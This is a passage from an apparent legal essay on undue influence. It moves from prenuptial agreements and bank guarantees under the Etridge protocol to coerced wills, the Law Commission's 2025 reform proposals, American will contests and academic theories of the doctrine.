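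The solicitor explained that Ms Thorne would get nothing if the couple separated within three years. If they separated later without children, she would get a single payment of $50,000, which the solicitor called "piteously small". Mr Kennedy had at least $18 million. The solicitor also recognised the pressure on Ms Thorne, warning her in writing that she had to sign, however unfair the agreement was, for the wedding to go ahead. She signed four days before the ceremony. In November, while she was taking advice on the second agreement, Mr Kennedy telephoned to ask how much longer she would be.

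*Thorn in the Side of Prenuptial Agreements?* (Barnett, 2017) records that five judges found undue influence, while Justice Nettle left the point undecided and Justice Gordon disagreed with the majority. The majority said that the gap between what Ms Thorne understood her solicitor to be telling her and what she then did could itself support an inference of undue influence. A solicitor's warning would normally help the person who wants to enforce an agreement, but in this case it became evidence against him.

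Maher and Puttick explain the result by distinguishing two purposes of advice. It can inform the client, so that she knows what she is signing, or emancipate her, so that she can refuse. They find that English and Australian judges have long required emancipation in disputes between the influenced person and the person who influenced her. Lord Justice Millett, for example, said in *Credit Lyonnais v Burch* (1997) that the advice must leave the claimant as if she were free of the influence, and that it must cover whether she ought to enter the transaction at all. Earlier decisions had also held that advising a client against a transaction does not answer the presumption if she ignores the advice, because the influence that made her want to sign may also have made her ignore it.

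Judges also consider whether the donor was actually free. It is not enough that the recipient reasonably believed she was. A nephew who sends his aunt to an excellent solicitor, pays the bill and stays out of the room may still lose the gift. This is a little hard on an honest nephew, although he gave nothing in return for the gift.

Under *Re Coomber*, a solicitor's disapproval does not by itself defeat a transaction, and under *Thorne*, a solicitor's involvement does not by itself save one. The two can be reconciled by looking at why the client ignored the advice. Suppose an aunt wants to give her house to the nephew who manages her money, and her solicitor tells her it is a bad idea. She might reply that she knows the risks, has already provided for her daughters, and has wanted him to have the house for years, or she might say that she can't possibly upset him. The first reply is good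 evidence that the decision is her own, while the second suggests that no amount of explanation would have helped.

The trial judge found that Ms Thorne believed she had no choice but to sign, and this was more of a difficulty for her than any shortage of information. The High Court noted that she did not consider that Mr Kennedy might leave her, and thought only about what would happen if he died first. But even if she had considered every clause, her solicitor could not have given her a visa or somewhere to live. Mr Kennedy could have done more to free her than any lawyer, for instance by showing her the terms before she moved to Australia. He had told her from the start that she would have to "sign paper", but she first learned what the paper contained at the solicitor's office.

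Critics of the decision, whose objections Maher and Puttick collect, worry that it treats adults as incapable of making decisions even after a lawyer has advised them. The critics also see a perverse incentive, because the more strongly a solicitor advises against an agreement, the better the client's chance of escaping it later. She might therefore sign it for the immediate benefits and plan to have it set aside.

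The worry about incentives seems overstated. Ms Thorne's decision to sign suggested undue influence because she depended on Mr Kennedy for almost everything. If a woman with her own home and career signed the same document against the same advice, a judge would have much less reason to infer that anyone had dominated her. The loss of certainty is a more serious problem. Someone in Mr Kennedy's position who wants a fair agreement can no longer rely on a solicitor's signature to keep it from being set aside. He can improve his chances by starting early, since the majority thought it relevant whether the weaker party had time to reflect on the advice.

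### When the other party is a lender

In these cases the person with influence was also the person who stood to gain from the transaction. A bank is often in a different position. Suppose a wife guarantees her husband's business loan, promising to pay if he does not, and pledges her share of the home. If he obtained her signature by undue influence, she has a good complaint against him, but the bank has lent money and may know nothing about the influence.

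Traditionally, she could escape the guarantee only if the bank knew of her husband's misconduct. The House of Lords changed this in *Barclays Bank v O'Brien* (1993). A bank can now lose its security if the circumstances should have alerted it to the risk and it failed to take reasonable steps. Lawyers say that a bank in those circumstances is "put on inquiry". Lord Nicholls admitted in *Etridge* that the phrase is a misnomer, because the bank does not have to inquire into anything. It must reduce the risk that the wife signs under a misunderstanding or under her husband's influence.

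Lord Nicholls set a low threshold for putting a bank on inquiry. It is enough that the guarantor's relationship with the borrower is non-commercial, so the bank does not have to work out how much a particular wife trusts her husband or a daughter her father. He saw the beginnings of this wider rule in *Burch*, where a junior employee who owned no shares in her employer's company had given an unlimited guarantee of its overdraft, secured on her flat. A bank that lends to a couple for their joint purposes is not on inquiry, which is why Mrs Pitt lost to her lender.

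The bank may explain the risks to the guarantor itself, but banks prefer to rely on a solicitor. A bank that does so must follow what lenders now call the Etridge protocol:

1. It contacts the wife directly and asks her to choose a solicitor. It tells her that it wants the solicitor's written confirmation so that she cannot later dispute that the documents bind her.
2. It sends the solicitor the financial information he needs, normally including the husband's existing debts and the amount and terms of the new loan.
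3. If it suspects that her husband has misled her or that she is not acting freely, it tells the solicitor why.
4. It obtains the solicitor's written confirmation that he has explained the documents and their practical consequences to her.

The solicitor must meet the wife face to face, without her husband present, and explain in plain language that she could lose her home and go bankrupt, and that the decision is hers alone. He may also act for her husband if he sees no conflict of interest. Lord Nicholls recognised that a wife might speak less freely to her husband's solicitor, but thought the cost of requiring a separate one outweighed the benefit.

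The protocol mainly remedies ignorance. Lord Nicholls said the most a bank can be expected to do is satisfy itself that someone has made clear to the wife what the transaction means in practice. Lord Bingham, who sat with him, thought the steps should virtually eliminate the risk that a husband has misled his wife about the facts, but would only reduce the risk that he has coerced her.

A solicitor could easily complete the protocol for a wife in Ms Thorne's position. He would explain everything, advise her not to sign, and truthfully confirm to the bank that he had explained the documents. The bank could then normally enforce the guarantee, but the same advice would not protect her husband if she sought to undo an agreement with him. The High Court expressly limited its reasoning in *Thorne* to agreements between the two people concerned. Treating the bank and the husband differently is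 defensible because the husband is responsible for the pressure and the bank usually cannot see it.

### A loan with two purposes

Until 2025, it was unclear what a lender should do when a loan was partly for a couple's joint purposes and partly for one of them. *Etridge*, a barrister's guide for lenders (Pavlovich, 2025), describes how the Supreme Court settled the point that year in *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank*. Ms Waller-Edwards and her partner, Mr Bishop, borrowed £384,000 together. About a tenth of it, £39,500, paid off his car finance and credit card.

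The lower courts had looked at the transaction as a whole and asked whether it was, as a matter of fact and degree, a joint loan. The Supreme Court rejected this approach. A lender must follow the protocol if more than a trivial part of the loan makes one borrower liable for the other's debts. Otherwise a lender could avoid the protocol by combining a loan that requires it with one that doesn't.

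The £142,000 that Mr Bishop used for a divorce payment to his former wife hurt Ms Waller-Edwards more than the £39,500 did. But the lender did not know about the divorce payment, and the rule depends on what the lender can see, so it was the smaller sum that mattered. Pavlovich welcomes the "workable simplicity" the court aimed for, but points out that lenders will now need the protocol more often. They may still argue about which sums are too small to count, and some will probably follow the protocol whenever they are in doubt.

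### Whom the certificate protects

Counsel for the wives in *Etridge* argued that legal advice of this kind was a fiction and the whole system "a charade". Solicitors often gave only the most perfunctory advice, and everyone knew this, including the banks. Auchmuty (2010), in *Judgment*, develops the objection in an opinion written as though she had been one of the judges. She argues that *O'Brien* was supposed to make banks take some care, but that they passed the whole burden to solicitors. The judges in *O'Brien* had wanted a bank to meet the wife in private, but banks never adopted the practice because they thought such meetings would expose them to more risk.

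She has strong evidence from the appeals of three women, all of whom lost. Mrs Etridge's solicitor gave her no explanation but told the bank that he had, and the bank released the money before his certificate arrived. Mrs Gill's solicitor did advise her, but both believed her liability was limited to £36,000 when the loan was for £100,000. Mrs Coleman saw a solicitor's managing clerk, who asked her husband whether he had explained the documents, took his word that he had, and asked her to sign.

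These events predate the protocol, which Auchmuty welcomes as an improvement. The information a bank must now send would probably have corrected Mrs Gill's mistake. But the underlying difficulty remains, because a bank may still rely on a solicitor's confirmation unless it knows, or ought to realise, that he has not advised the wife properly. The Estates Gazette reports a later appeal in which the court held that a bank's standard form of confirmation was good enough, although it was not well worded.

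Lord Nicholls defended the arrangement on practical grounds. For most couples the home is their most valuable asset, and they should be free to borrow against it. At the time, businesses with fewer than ten employees made up about 95% of all British businesses and provided nearly a third of employment. Second mortgages were a significant source of money for starting them. If a bank could not trust a wife's signature, it would not lend. The bank could not find out the truth by asking, because many wives would resent questions about their marriages and a solicitor would seldom have the material to check the answers. Lord Clyde, another judge, insisted that the steps were sensible precautions and not a "ritual".

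Auchmuty replies that lenders always threaten to withdraw credit when judges ask more of them, and that they have never done it. Even if the threat is real, the need for certainty is a better reason to protect a bank from influence it could not have detected than to let it pay out before any confirmation arrives, since waiting for a letter is a small burden.

Lord Nicholls said that a wife who is badly advised can sue her solicitor. That remedy may be worth little, because a solicitor pays only for the loss that his failure caused. Mrs Etridge's solicitors admitted failing in their duty, but the judge awarded her £2 because he thought she would have signed even after a full explanation. The Court of Appeal agreed that if she had refused, the family would have lost their deposit and had nowhere to live. The same reasoning would apply to a wife so dominated by her husband that she would have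 signed no matter what her solicitor said. She would recover almost nothing from the solicitor, and the bank could still take the house.

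## Why the law of wills permits persuasion and forbids coercion

If Mr Pritler had left his investments to Mrs Osborn in a will, she would have had a much better chance of keeping them. English judges do not presume undue influence from a testator's relationship with a beneficiary of the will, even if the testator depended on that person for everything. Mr Pritler's cousins would have had to prove that Mrs Osborn coerced him, and the trial judge had found that the idea of giving her the investments was entirely his.

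### Led but not driven

Sir J. P. Wilde, later Lord Penzance, told the jury in *Hall v Hall* (1868) that a testator "may be led but not driven". A beneficiary may persuade her, appeal to her affections, and remind her of past services or of how poor he will be without a legacy. Pressure invalidates a will only if it is strong enough to "overpower the volition without convincing the judgment". This can happen without force or threats, for example when a testator wants some peace and gives in to someone who will not stop asking. Lord Justice Newey relied on Wilde's explanation in the Court of Appeal's *Rita Rea v Remo Rea & Ors* (2024), the leading modern case.

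Suppose a woman tells her elderly father every Sunday that she gave up her career to nurse him and ought to have his house. After some months he agrees and changes his will. Another father hears the same speech from his daughter every Sunday. He still thinks his children should share the house, but he is ill and tired of arguing, so he signs a will leaving it to her. Only the second will is invalid, even though the daughters behaved in the same way. The difference is what the fathers thought when they signed, and nobody can ask them because a will takes effect only after its maker has died.

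In *Wingrove v Wingrove* (1885), Sir James Hannen told a jury to imagine what the testator would have said if he could have spoken freely. The testator was coerced if he would have said "this is not my wish, but I must do it", but not if someone had brought him to want the result, even by appealing to considerations that the jury found immoral. Hannen accepted that very little pressure may coerce a dying person, and that merely talking to him might wear him out. But a challenger must prove that the beneficiary used his power over the testator and that this produced the will, not just that he had the power.

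Lord Eldon's question about how the intention was produced therefore matters much less for wills. A testator who sincerely wants what her will provides has not been coerced, however she came to want it.

*Parfitt v Lawless* (1872) shows how much influence the law permits. A Roman Catholic priest lived for years in the testator's household as chaplain and was for a time her confessor. She left him the residue of her estate, meaning what remained after debts and specific gifts. Lord Penzance held that there was no evidence of undue influence for a jury to consider, since nobody had shown that the priest interfered in the making of the will. He said a parent, husband or attorney may lawfully use the natural influence of his position to obtain a legacy, as long as the testator understands what she is doing and remains a free agent.

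If Miss Allcard had died while still a sister, her family could not have used the presumption to challenge her will in Miss Skinner's favour. They might have pointed to the rule of obedience, since Wilde's examples of undue pressure include yielding to a "moral command". But he meant yielding to escape distress, and Miss Allcard seems to have obeyed at first because she believed in the work.

### Reasons for a separate rule

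Lord Penzance reasoned that wills should be treated differently from lifetime gifts because a person who receives a lifetime gift takes part in the transaction and can fairly be expected to explain it. A person who receives a legacy may have known nothing about it until the testator died. If the law required him to show how the testator came to choose him, he would often lose because he did not know.

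This is a good reason not to presume influence against every beneficiary, but it does little to justify protecting one who found the lawyer, drove the testator to the appointment and sat beside her while she gave instructions. A rule could easily distinguish beneficiaries who helped arrange the will from those who did not.

Another reason is that a testator keeps her property while she lives and can change her will. That is why the lawyer in *Inche Noriah* should have suggested a will to his client. This reason is weaker when the influence lasts until death, because the power to revoke a will is of little use to someone who is afraid to use it or has lost the capacity to make another.

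People also usually leave their property to those they love and depend on. If judges presumed undue influence whenever a testator relied on the beneficiary, they would have to investigate a large share of ordinary family wills. The lifetime rule avoids this problem by applying only to transactions that call for explanation, so this reason alone doesn't show that a presumption would be unworkable for wills.

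The most persuasive reason is that a testator can't make another will if a judge wrongly rejects hers. With a lifetime gift, the person asking the court to set it aside is often the giver herself, and she can make the gift again if she changes her mind. The people who challenge a will usually stand to gain, and some may be people the testator meant to exclude. English law gives great weight to testamentary freedom, the right to leave one's property as one likes, and a rule that made wills easy to set aside would let disappointed relatives defeat that freedom. But coercion defeats it too, and the testator can't correct a court's mistake in upholding a coerced will either. The argument supports caution about setting wills aside more than it supports any particular burden of proof.

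### Knowledge and approval

English judges have another way to deal with suspicious wills. Whoever asks a court to recognise a will must show that the testator knew and approved its contents. Judges usually infer this when a person with capacity signed a properly witnessed document, but they do so less readily when something about the will looks suspicious.

In *Barry v Butlin* (1838), the testator had excluded his son and left a substantial gift to the attorney who drew up the will. Baron Parke said in the Privy Council that when the person who prepares a will benefits from it, the court should be suspicious and should not uphold the will until the evidence removes the suspicion. In that case the evidence removed it, and the court upheld the will.

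In *Wintle v Nye* (1959), a solicitor had drafted a complicated will for an elderly client, Miss Wells, who had little experience of business. It left him the residue of her estate, which turned out to be very large. A jury found for him, but the House of Lords overturned the verdict because the trial judge had not made clear to the jury how much the solicitor had to prove. Miss Wells might have understood each clause as he read it to her without realising that together they would leave him so much.

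This rule helps a challenger because the person defending the will bears the burden of proof, and the challenger does not have to accuse anyone of coercion. But the rule only tests whether the testator understood the will, so it does not help when a man knows what his will says and signs it out of fear.

The Law Commission, the independent law reform body for England and Wales, was concerned about a tendency to attack wills for lack of knowledge and approval when the real worry was undue influence. The draft Bill in *Modernising Wills Law* (2025) would put the requirement of knowledge and approval into statute. The testator would ordinarily have to understand that she was making a will, and understand its content and broad effect. This would limit the rule to questions of understanding and leave claims about pressure to the law of undue influence.

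### *Rea v Rea*

In 1986, soon after her divorce, Anna Rea made a will dividing her property equally among her four children. After she had a heart attack in 2009, her daughter Rita moved in and became her main carer. Two of her three sons, David and Nino, helped for part of 2015 but stopped that November. A few days later, Rita made an appointment with a solicitor, and Anna, who was 85 and used a wheelchair, gave instructions for a new will leaving Rita the house.

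The solicitor, Mrs Sukul, wanted to see Anna alone, but Anna insisted that Rita stay. According to Mrs Sukul's notes, Anna said that her sons had abandoned her. Rita suggested gifts to the grandchildren and to a friend who lived with them, and Anna refused. Mrs Sukul then asked Anna's doctor to assess her. He found that she had capacity and asked whether anyone was putting pressure on her, and she said no. In December, Anna saw Mrs Sukul without Rita, changed the draft so that all four children would share the residue, and signed it.

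Anna's sons learned of the will after she died in 2016. The dispute took two trials and three appeals, partly because the first judge had wrongly limited Rita's cross-examination. At the second trial, in 2023, Judge Hodge found that Anna had capacity and knew and approved the will, but that Rita had coerced her.

The judge had no direct evidence of coercion and relied on the combined effect of several facts. Anna was frail and depended on Rita, who had a forceful personality. The new will came days after the brothers stopped helping and overturned one that had stood for almost thirty years. Neither woman told anyone about it. He also thought that Rita had lied about how the will came about. She claimed that the only change her mother had mentioned beforehand was a wish to be cremated, yet the will left the funeral arrangements to Rita.

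The Court of Appeal reversed him in February 2024 and upheld the will. Newey found that each of the facts fitted persuasion at least as well as coercion. A forceful daughter may persuade her mother without coercing her. Rita might have lied to hide that she had encouraged the new will, even though she was entitled to encourage it. Anna had good reasons to favour the child who had looked after her for six years, and she had shown that she could reject Rita's suggestions.

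The same mistaken belief can count differently in a dispute over a will and one over a lifetime gift. Anna told her doctor that Rita had nothing, but Rita owned a flat, which later left her with about £186,000. Newey thought that if Anna did not know this, her mistake made it more likely that she wanted to leave Rita the house, and so less likely that Rita had to force her. In a dispute over a lifetime gift, the same mistake might have helped to get the gift set aside, because the donor had not given it fully informed thought.

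A person challenging a will for coercion must prove that coercion is more likely than not. The Court of Appeal held that the challenger fails if another explanation is just as likely, but does not have to rule out every innocent explanation, although some older cases suggested otherwise. Newey added that judges may often start by assuming that coercion is improbable, because beneficiaries are more likely to rely on affection, gratitude or persuasion.

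That assumption is plausible for wills in general, but less clearly right when a housebound testator changes her will in favour of the carer she depends on. In an earlier case that Newey quoted, Lord Hoffmann said that an animal seen in Regent's Park is more likely to be an Alsatian than a lioness. Lady Hale later pointed out that this changes if somebody sees the animal in the zoo, beside the lions' enclosure, with the door open. Likewise, a judge who starts from how beneficiaries usually behave may give too little weight to the testator's unusual situation.

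Still, *Rea* seems correctly decided on the evidence. An experienced solicitor and a doctor had both spoken to Anna without her daughter in the room, and neither saw any sign of coercion. The Gazette's *Wills and undue influence* also reports the case of Mrs Jones, who signed her will with no lawyer or doctor involved. Her daughter Ceri denied helping to prepare it, but there was evidence that she had. Ceri also distanced her mother from family, friends, social workers and the police. The judge found that Ceri had overcome her mother's volition without convincing her judgment, and held the will invalid. A challenger can therefore win without a witness to the pressure, but needs evidence that fits coercion better than persuasion.

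### The Law Commission's proposal

Such evidence is often impossible to get. The people best placed to describe what happened are the testator, who is dead, and the beneficiary, who has a motive to deny any coercion. The Society of Will Writers, a trade body, says that allegations of undue influence are common in disputes over wills but rarely succeed. The summary of the Law Commission's *Modernising Wills Law* concludes that the current law makes these claims too hard to prove and so fails to protect vulnerable people from financial abuse.

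In May 2025 the Law Commission recommended that judges be allowed to infer undue influence from reasonable grounds to suspect it. Under clause 15 of its draft Bill, someone challenging a will would allege that a particular person exerted undue influence and produce evidence giving reasonable grounds to suspect it. The judge would have to consider that person's conduct in relation to the will, any relationship of influence between that person and the testator, and the circumstances in which the testator made the will, and could also consider other matters. If the grounds were good enough, the judge could find undue influence unless the other side proved on the balance of probabilities that it did not occur.

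The Bill would keep the coercion test from *Hall v Hall* almost word for word, so a daughter could still lawfully persuade her father to leave her the house. It would change how people prove coercion, which could matter a great deal when the evidence is evenly balanced.

The Law Commission describes this as a shift in the evidential burden, but the Bill goes further than *Etridge*. Under *Etridge*, the claimant must still persuade the judge in the end that there was undue influence, whereas clause 15 would require the person defending the will to persuade the judge that there was none. However, the clause provides only that the judge "may" infer undue influence, so the judge could decline to do so even after finding reasonable grounds to suspect it.

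*Rea* might have been decided differently under this rule. Anna depended on Rita, who arranged the first meeting and attended it, and a judge could reasonably have found that suspicious. Rita would then have had to prove to a trial judge who thought she was lying that she had not coerced her mother. The solicitor's and doctor's evidence ought still to have been enough. But it had not persuaded Judge Hodge, and the Court of Appeal would have had less reason to interfere.

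Mondaq's *The Law Commission's Recommendations On Bringing The Law On Inheritance* gives examples of behaviour that might count as suspicious under the reform: isolating the testator from relatives or friends, controlling her visits and telephone calls, insisting on being present when she talks to her lawyer, and drastic changes to her will in favour of someone who has only recently entered her life. The first three are good evidence because an honest persuader seldom needs to do them. The last is weaker evidence, since lonely people do make new friends.

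A practitioner writing in Today's Wills and Probate objected to what he called a "structured approach" to reform. He expected a long period of uncertainty while judges worked out what the new test meant, and he thought this would benefit lawyers who litigate and harm everyone else. He also thought that much would depend on whether a judge found the changes to a will fair and reasonable, though he conceded that judges already consider this.

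The second objection is more serious. A testator is entitled to be unfair. If a judge treats an unusual gift as suspicious, the people most likely to have to defend their legacies are those who do not fit other people's idea of a deserving beneficiary. The draft Bill does not list unfairness as a factor, but "the circumstances in which the will was made" is broad enough to include it. Judges could reduce this danger by asking for evidence of the beneficiary's conduct before they consider what he received.

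There is also some risk of speculative claims. A disappointed son might allege coercion to get a settlement from his stepmother. The need for reasonable grounds should stop the weakest claims at trial, but he could settle before then, and a vague threshold gives him leverage. Lord Penzance's worry about ignorant beneficiaries would also apply in some cases. If a nephew coerces his aunt into leaving part of her estate to him and part to his sister, the sister may have to defend a will she knows nothing about.

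These objections support a fairly demanding reading of "reasonable grounds". But a beneficiary who has kept everyone else away from the testator has made the evidence hard to find, so it seems fair to shift the burden to him and ask for an explanation.

The government has not said whether it will adopt the proposal. When the report appeared, the minister responsible, Sarah Sackman, welcomed it in a one-page statement, *Government response to the Law Commission report Making a Will*. She called the current law outdated and said that reform must not compromise existing freedoms or the protection of elderly and vulnerable people from undue influence. Under an agreed protocol, ministers were due to give the Law Commission an interim response by November 2025 and a full one by May 2026, but they missed both dates, according to the National Law Review's *One Year and Counting* (2026). Sackman told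 the House of Commons on 30 June 2026 that the government would respond "in due course", according to Westminster Brief's *Modernising Wills* (2026).

On 29 October 2026, Lord Foster, chair of the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee, wrote to her that "the course is now due". His letter concentrated on the delay and on electronic wills, which have attracted more public attention than undue influence. No full response had been given by 18 November, when Macfarlanes' *The Justice And Home Affairs Committee Calls Out The Government Delays* (2026) appeared, so *Rea* remains the law.

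### American will contests

American courts define undue influence over a will in much the same way, but many of them make it easier to prove. Under section 8.3 of the *Restatement (Third) of Property*, influence is undue if it overcame the testator's free will and caused her to make a gift she would not otherwise have made. The commentary allows courts to presume undue influence when the alleged influencer had a confidential relationship with the testator and the circumstances were suspicious. Such a relationship may arise because that person held a formal role, such as attorney, or because the testator relied on him or was subservient to him.

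Suspicious circumstances include the testator's poor health, the beneficiary's part in preparing the will, a lack of independent advice, and secrecy or haste. A judge may also ask whether a reasonable person would regard the will as unnatural, unjust or unfair, and this question has caused much of the difficulty.

Some states have gone further by statute. California presumes fraud or undue influence when a gift goes to the person who drafted the document. It presumes the same of many gifts to carers of dependent adults, if the giver signed while receiving that care or within 90 days of it. The drafter cannot rebut the presumption, while the carer can rebut it only with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the ordinary civil one. The statute exempts close relatives, spouses, cohabitants, and some friends who provided care without pay. The presumption also does not apply if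 an independent lawyer counsels the giver and certifies that the gift is not the product of undue influence.

A paid nurse in Rita's position would therefore face a strong presumption in California, but Rita would not, because she was Anna's daughter. This exemption makes some sense because people expect to leave their houses to their children rather than their nurses. But a daughter who lives with her mother has more opportunity to coerce her than a nurse who visits twice a week, and the exemption leaves the mother without the presumption's protection.

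California is one of several states that have strengthened the law in response to the financial abuse of elderly people. Legislators there worried that bad behaviour went unchallenged because a lawsuit often cost more than the heirs could hope to recover. Besides the new presumptions, states have allowed claimants to sue for undue influence as a form of elder abuse and to recover more from people who acted in bad faith.

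Researchers who analysed nearly 7,000 recent California probate and trust cases measured success as the share of the maximum possible recovery that each claimant obtained, in damages or settlement. Claimants who used the newer rules obtained a larger share than those who relied only on the traditional ones. This suggests that the reforms have changed what claimants stand to gain by suing, but it doesn't show that judges now catch more coercion. People with strong evidence may be more likely to use the new rules, and a higher settlement may reflect the beneficiary's fear of losing and paying more. The researchers also found that claimants often file both a probate case and a civil claim about the same events, which duplicates work and may produce inconsistent results.

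### Do judges protect conventional families?

The standard example of bias in this area is a Mississippi case, *In re Will of Moses* (1969). Fannie Moses, a businesswoman who had been widowed three times, left most of her property to Clarence Holland, her attorney and lover, who was fifteen years younger than she was. A lawyer with no connection to Holland drew up the will, and nobody showed that Holland had taken part in preparing it. The Supreme Court of Mississippi still refused to uphold it. The majority thought that the relationship raised a presumption of undue influence, and that the independent lawyer had not rebutted it because he had only written down what she wanted, without discussing with her whether it was wise to leave her property to a man in Holland's position.

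The judges seem to have disapproved of the affair. Few lawyers would ask a married woman why she wanted to provide for a younger husband. But Holland was also Mrs Moses's attorney, and lawyers have to explain large gifts from their clients whether or not they are romantically involved. The court therefore had good reason to be suspicious, although it asked too much of the independent lawyer. Under the English coercion test, Holland would very probably have kept the property.

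In *Why the Testamentary Doctrine of Undue Influence Should Be Abolished*, Spivack (2010) argues that cases of bias are typical. She says almost every critic of the doctrine has complained that it is supposed to protect testamentary freedom but in practice keeps property within families, or at least within relationships that judges and juries find normal. Testators who leave everything to their spouses and children need little protection from the courts. Testamentary freedom matters most to people with unusual wishes, and under a vague doctrine jurors can treat those wishes as a sign of someone else's influence.

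The Californian researchers tested this charge and found no meaningful link between the result of a case and the parties' relationship to the person who had died. This is a substantial reply because the critics had relied mainly on reported appeals, which are a small and unusual selection of disputes. The finding doesn't show that the judges in older cases were fair, and it comes from a single state with some unusual statutes. It also leaves out people who gave up a legacy because they expected a hostile jury. But a few striking cases are no longer enough to show that American courts still generally use the doctrine to protect conventional families.

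Spivack tests her proposal on a case that seems to count against it. Rose Lakatosh was an elderly woman in Pennsylvania who was estranged from her family. In 1988, Roger Jacobs befriended her and began visiting every day, driving her to appointments and helping around the house. Within a few months he suggested that she give him power of attorney, and she did. She also made a will, drafted by his second cousin, that left him all but $1,000 of her $268,000 estate. He used the power of attorney to transfer more than $128,000 of her money to himself and a girlfriend. By 1990 Lakatosh was living in squalor, with her taxes unpaid. She revoked the power of attorney that June and died in 1993, and the court rejected the will for undue influence.

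Spivack would accept Jacobs inheriting if abolishing the doctrine led to that. She points out that the doctrine did nothing for Mrs Lakatosh while Jacobs was robbing her. She also doubts that it was fair for relatives who had neglected Mrs Lakatosh to benefit instead of a man who had kept her company for a time. Mrs Lakatosh had called him an "angel of mercy". Spivack adds that the court could have rejected the will on other grounds. A recording of the signing suggested that Mrs Lakatosh's mind was weak, and Mrs Lakatosh believed that her nephew was trying to kill her.

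The first of these points is true, but it applies to almost every rule about wills, since a will has no effect until death. A person who expects to lose the inheritance still has less reason to coerce the testator. The court was not supposed to decide whether the relatives deserved the money. If Jacobs produced the will by overpowering Mrs Lakatosh, it was not her will, and her family inherited because the law needs some rule for people who leave no valid one. The court had to weigh her affection for him, as evidence that she chose freely, against all the other evidence.

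Other grounds might well have been enough for Mrs Lakatosh. They would not help a testator whose son won't let her see her grandchildren until she signs, because she has capacity, she knows what the will says, and he hasn't lied to her. A court could call this duress, but it would then have to decide how much pressure is too much, and Spivack wants judges to stop asking that question.

Spivack also objects on philosophical grounds that judges look for a pure free will that nobody has. Aristotle described sailors who don't want to lose their cargo but choose to throw it overboard in a storm to save their lives. Spivack similarly imagines handing her watch to a mugger with a gun, and says that in those circumstances she does want to hand it over. On this view, describing a coerced testator as having no will of her own is misleading.

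That coerced people still make choices is a good objection to Wilde's language about overpowering the volition, but not to the rule against coercion. A mugging victim chooses to hand over her watch, but that doesn't entitle the mugger to keep it. Hannen's imaginary testator, who says that this is not his wish but he must do it, makes the same kind of choice. A judge can find that someone else wrongly arranged the testator's options without finding that he was unable to choose.

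Spivack proposes instead that legislatures decide openly what they care about. If they want to protect families, they can enact forced heirship, which reserves part of an estate for close relatives whatever the will says. This would be more honest than letting juries protect families case by case, but it would also override many freely made wills to deal with a few doubtful ones. Under forced heirship, Anna Rea's sons would have received a share of her house without proving anything against their sister, even though Anna had told two professionals that she did not want them to have it.

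To protect elderly people at risk of abuse, Spivack prefers stricter requirements for making a will and better criminal investigation. Stricter requirements would produce evidence while the testator is alive. For example, a rule that she must see an independent lawyer alone would give her a chance to say she did not want to sign. But it would invalidate many honest homemade wills, and a frightened testator might still tell the lawyer that everything was fine, particularly if she had to go home with the person she feared.

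## Three explanations of why these choices are set aside

A coerced will is wrong because the beneficiary did something to the testator that he had no right to do. Lifetime gifts need a different explanation, because courts can set them aside even when the recipient has behaved well. Miss Skinner did nothing to Miss Allcard that the judges could criticise, but the Court of Appeal would still have made her return the railway stock if the claim had come in time.

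Later judges usually quote Lord Justice Cotton's explanation that the court acts on public policy, to prevent abuse of influence, and "not on the ground that any wrongful act has in fact been committed". In the Court of Appeal in *Hammond v Osborn*, Sir Martin Nourse added that this policy requires positive proof that the recipient has not betrayed or abused the donor's trust.

People who disagree about the doctrine can all quote Cotton, because he denied that the recipient must have done wrong but said the purpose was to prevent abuse, which is a kind of wrong. "Public policy" is also not very informative. When the Court of Appeal relied on it again in 2004, Jason Neyers, a Canadian law professor, complained to an online discussion group that he would like to know which policy the judges meant and why it should outweigh others such as certainty. He also asked why he should have to look out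 for someone else's best interests.

Academic lawyers have given three main explanations. They disagree about whether the problem is the giver's judgment, the recipient's conduct or the relationship between the two.

### Impaired judgment

In *On the Nature of Undue Influence* (1997), Birks and Chin exclude cases of improper pressure, which they think judges should classify as duress. In the remaining cases, in their view, the only ground for undoing the transaction is that the claimant's relationship with the other party markedly impaired her capacity for independent judgment. They call this "excessive dependence" and contrast it with "victimization", a word they think implies wicked exploitation.

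The law of mistake supports them. Sheehan (2016) notes in *Defendant-Sided Unjust Factors* that someone who pays money by mistake can recover it without proving anything about the recipient except that he received it. If a man types the wrong account number and sends £500 to a stranger, the stranger must give it back, even if he is honest. Miss Allcard meant Miss Skinner to have the stock, but she formed that intention when she was in no position to judge for herself. If a defect in the payer's intention is enough to justify recovery, a defect in the giver's judgment might be too.

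This account also fits the current test. In the Privy Council's *Nature Resorts Ltd v First Citizens Bank Ltd* (2022), Lord Briggs and Lord Burrows described undue influence as one person having so much influence over another that the person influenced "does not exercise a free judgment". Lord Burrows repeated the test in the Privy Council's *Della Vallery Nolan nee Jude and another v Vandyke Jude* (2024). The 2022 judgment, in a passage reproduced by the barristers' chambers 33 Bedford Row, cited Birks and Chin for the point that one can explain why courts undo transactions without classifying undue influence as a civil wrong. This does not fully endorse the account, because a judge can agree that the recipient need not have done wrong without agreeing that dependence is the whole explanation.

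Dependence doesn't explain who should give the property back. Suppose a woman leaves every decision to her brother, and on his instructions she sells her car to a dealer who has never heard of him. Her judgment is as impaired as if she had sold it to her brother. But the dealer can keep the car, because a third party loses his bargain only if he had notice of the influence or the influencer was acting as his agent. Birks and Chin therefore need a separate reason for protecting the dealer, and a reasonable one is that the law often protects innocent buyers from defects they couldn't see. Sheehan thinks the notice rule exists to avoid deterring banks from lending and is not evidence of what undue influence is.

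### Exploitation and failure to protect

Rick Bigwood, who wrote *Exploitative Contracts* (2003), argues that the law sets these choices aside because the recipient exploited the relationship or failed to protect the weaker person in it. This offers a reply to Neyers. The recipient doesn't normally have to look out for other people's interests, but he does if he has let someone rely on his judgment in place of her own. Sheehan calls this kind of reliance "deferential trust". A recipient who accepts it and then takes a large benefit without making sure the other person is protected has failed in his responsibility to her.

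The theory is much broader than a rule against wicked people because it also covers failure to protect. In *Daniel v Drew* (2005), Lord Justice Ward said that actual undue influence requires someone to do something "to twist the mind of the donor". He thought presumed undue influence is more about the recipient's failure to ensure that the donor has independent advice available.

Other judges have used harsher language. In *RBS v Chandra* (2011), which Sheehan discusses, Lord Justice Patten said that the cases are "replete with references to abuse of trust, exploitation and domination", which he took to describe conscious wrongdoing. Sheehan also reports that *Goff and Jones*, a leading treatise, calls the wrongdoing view dominant.

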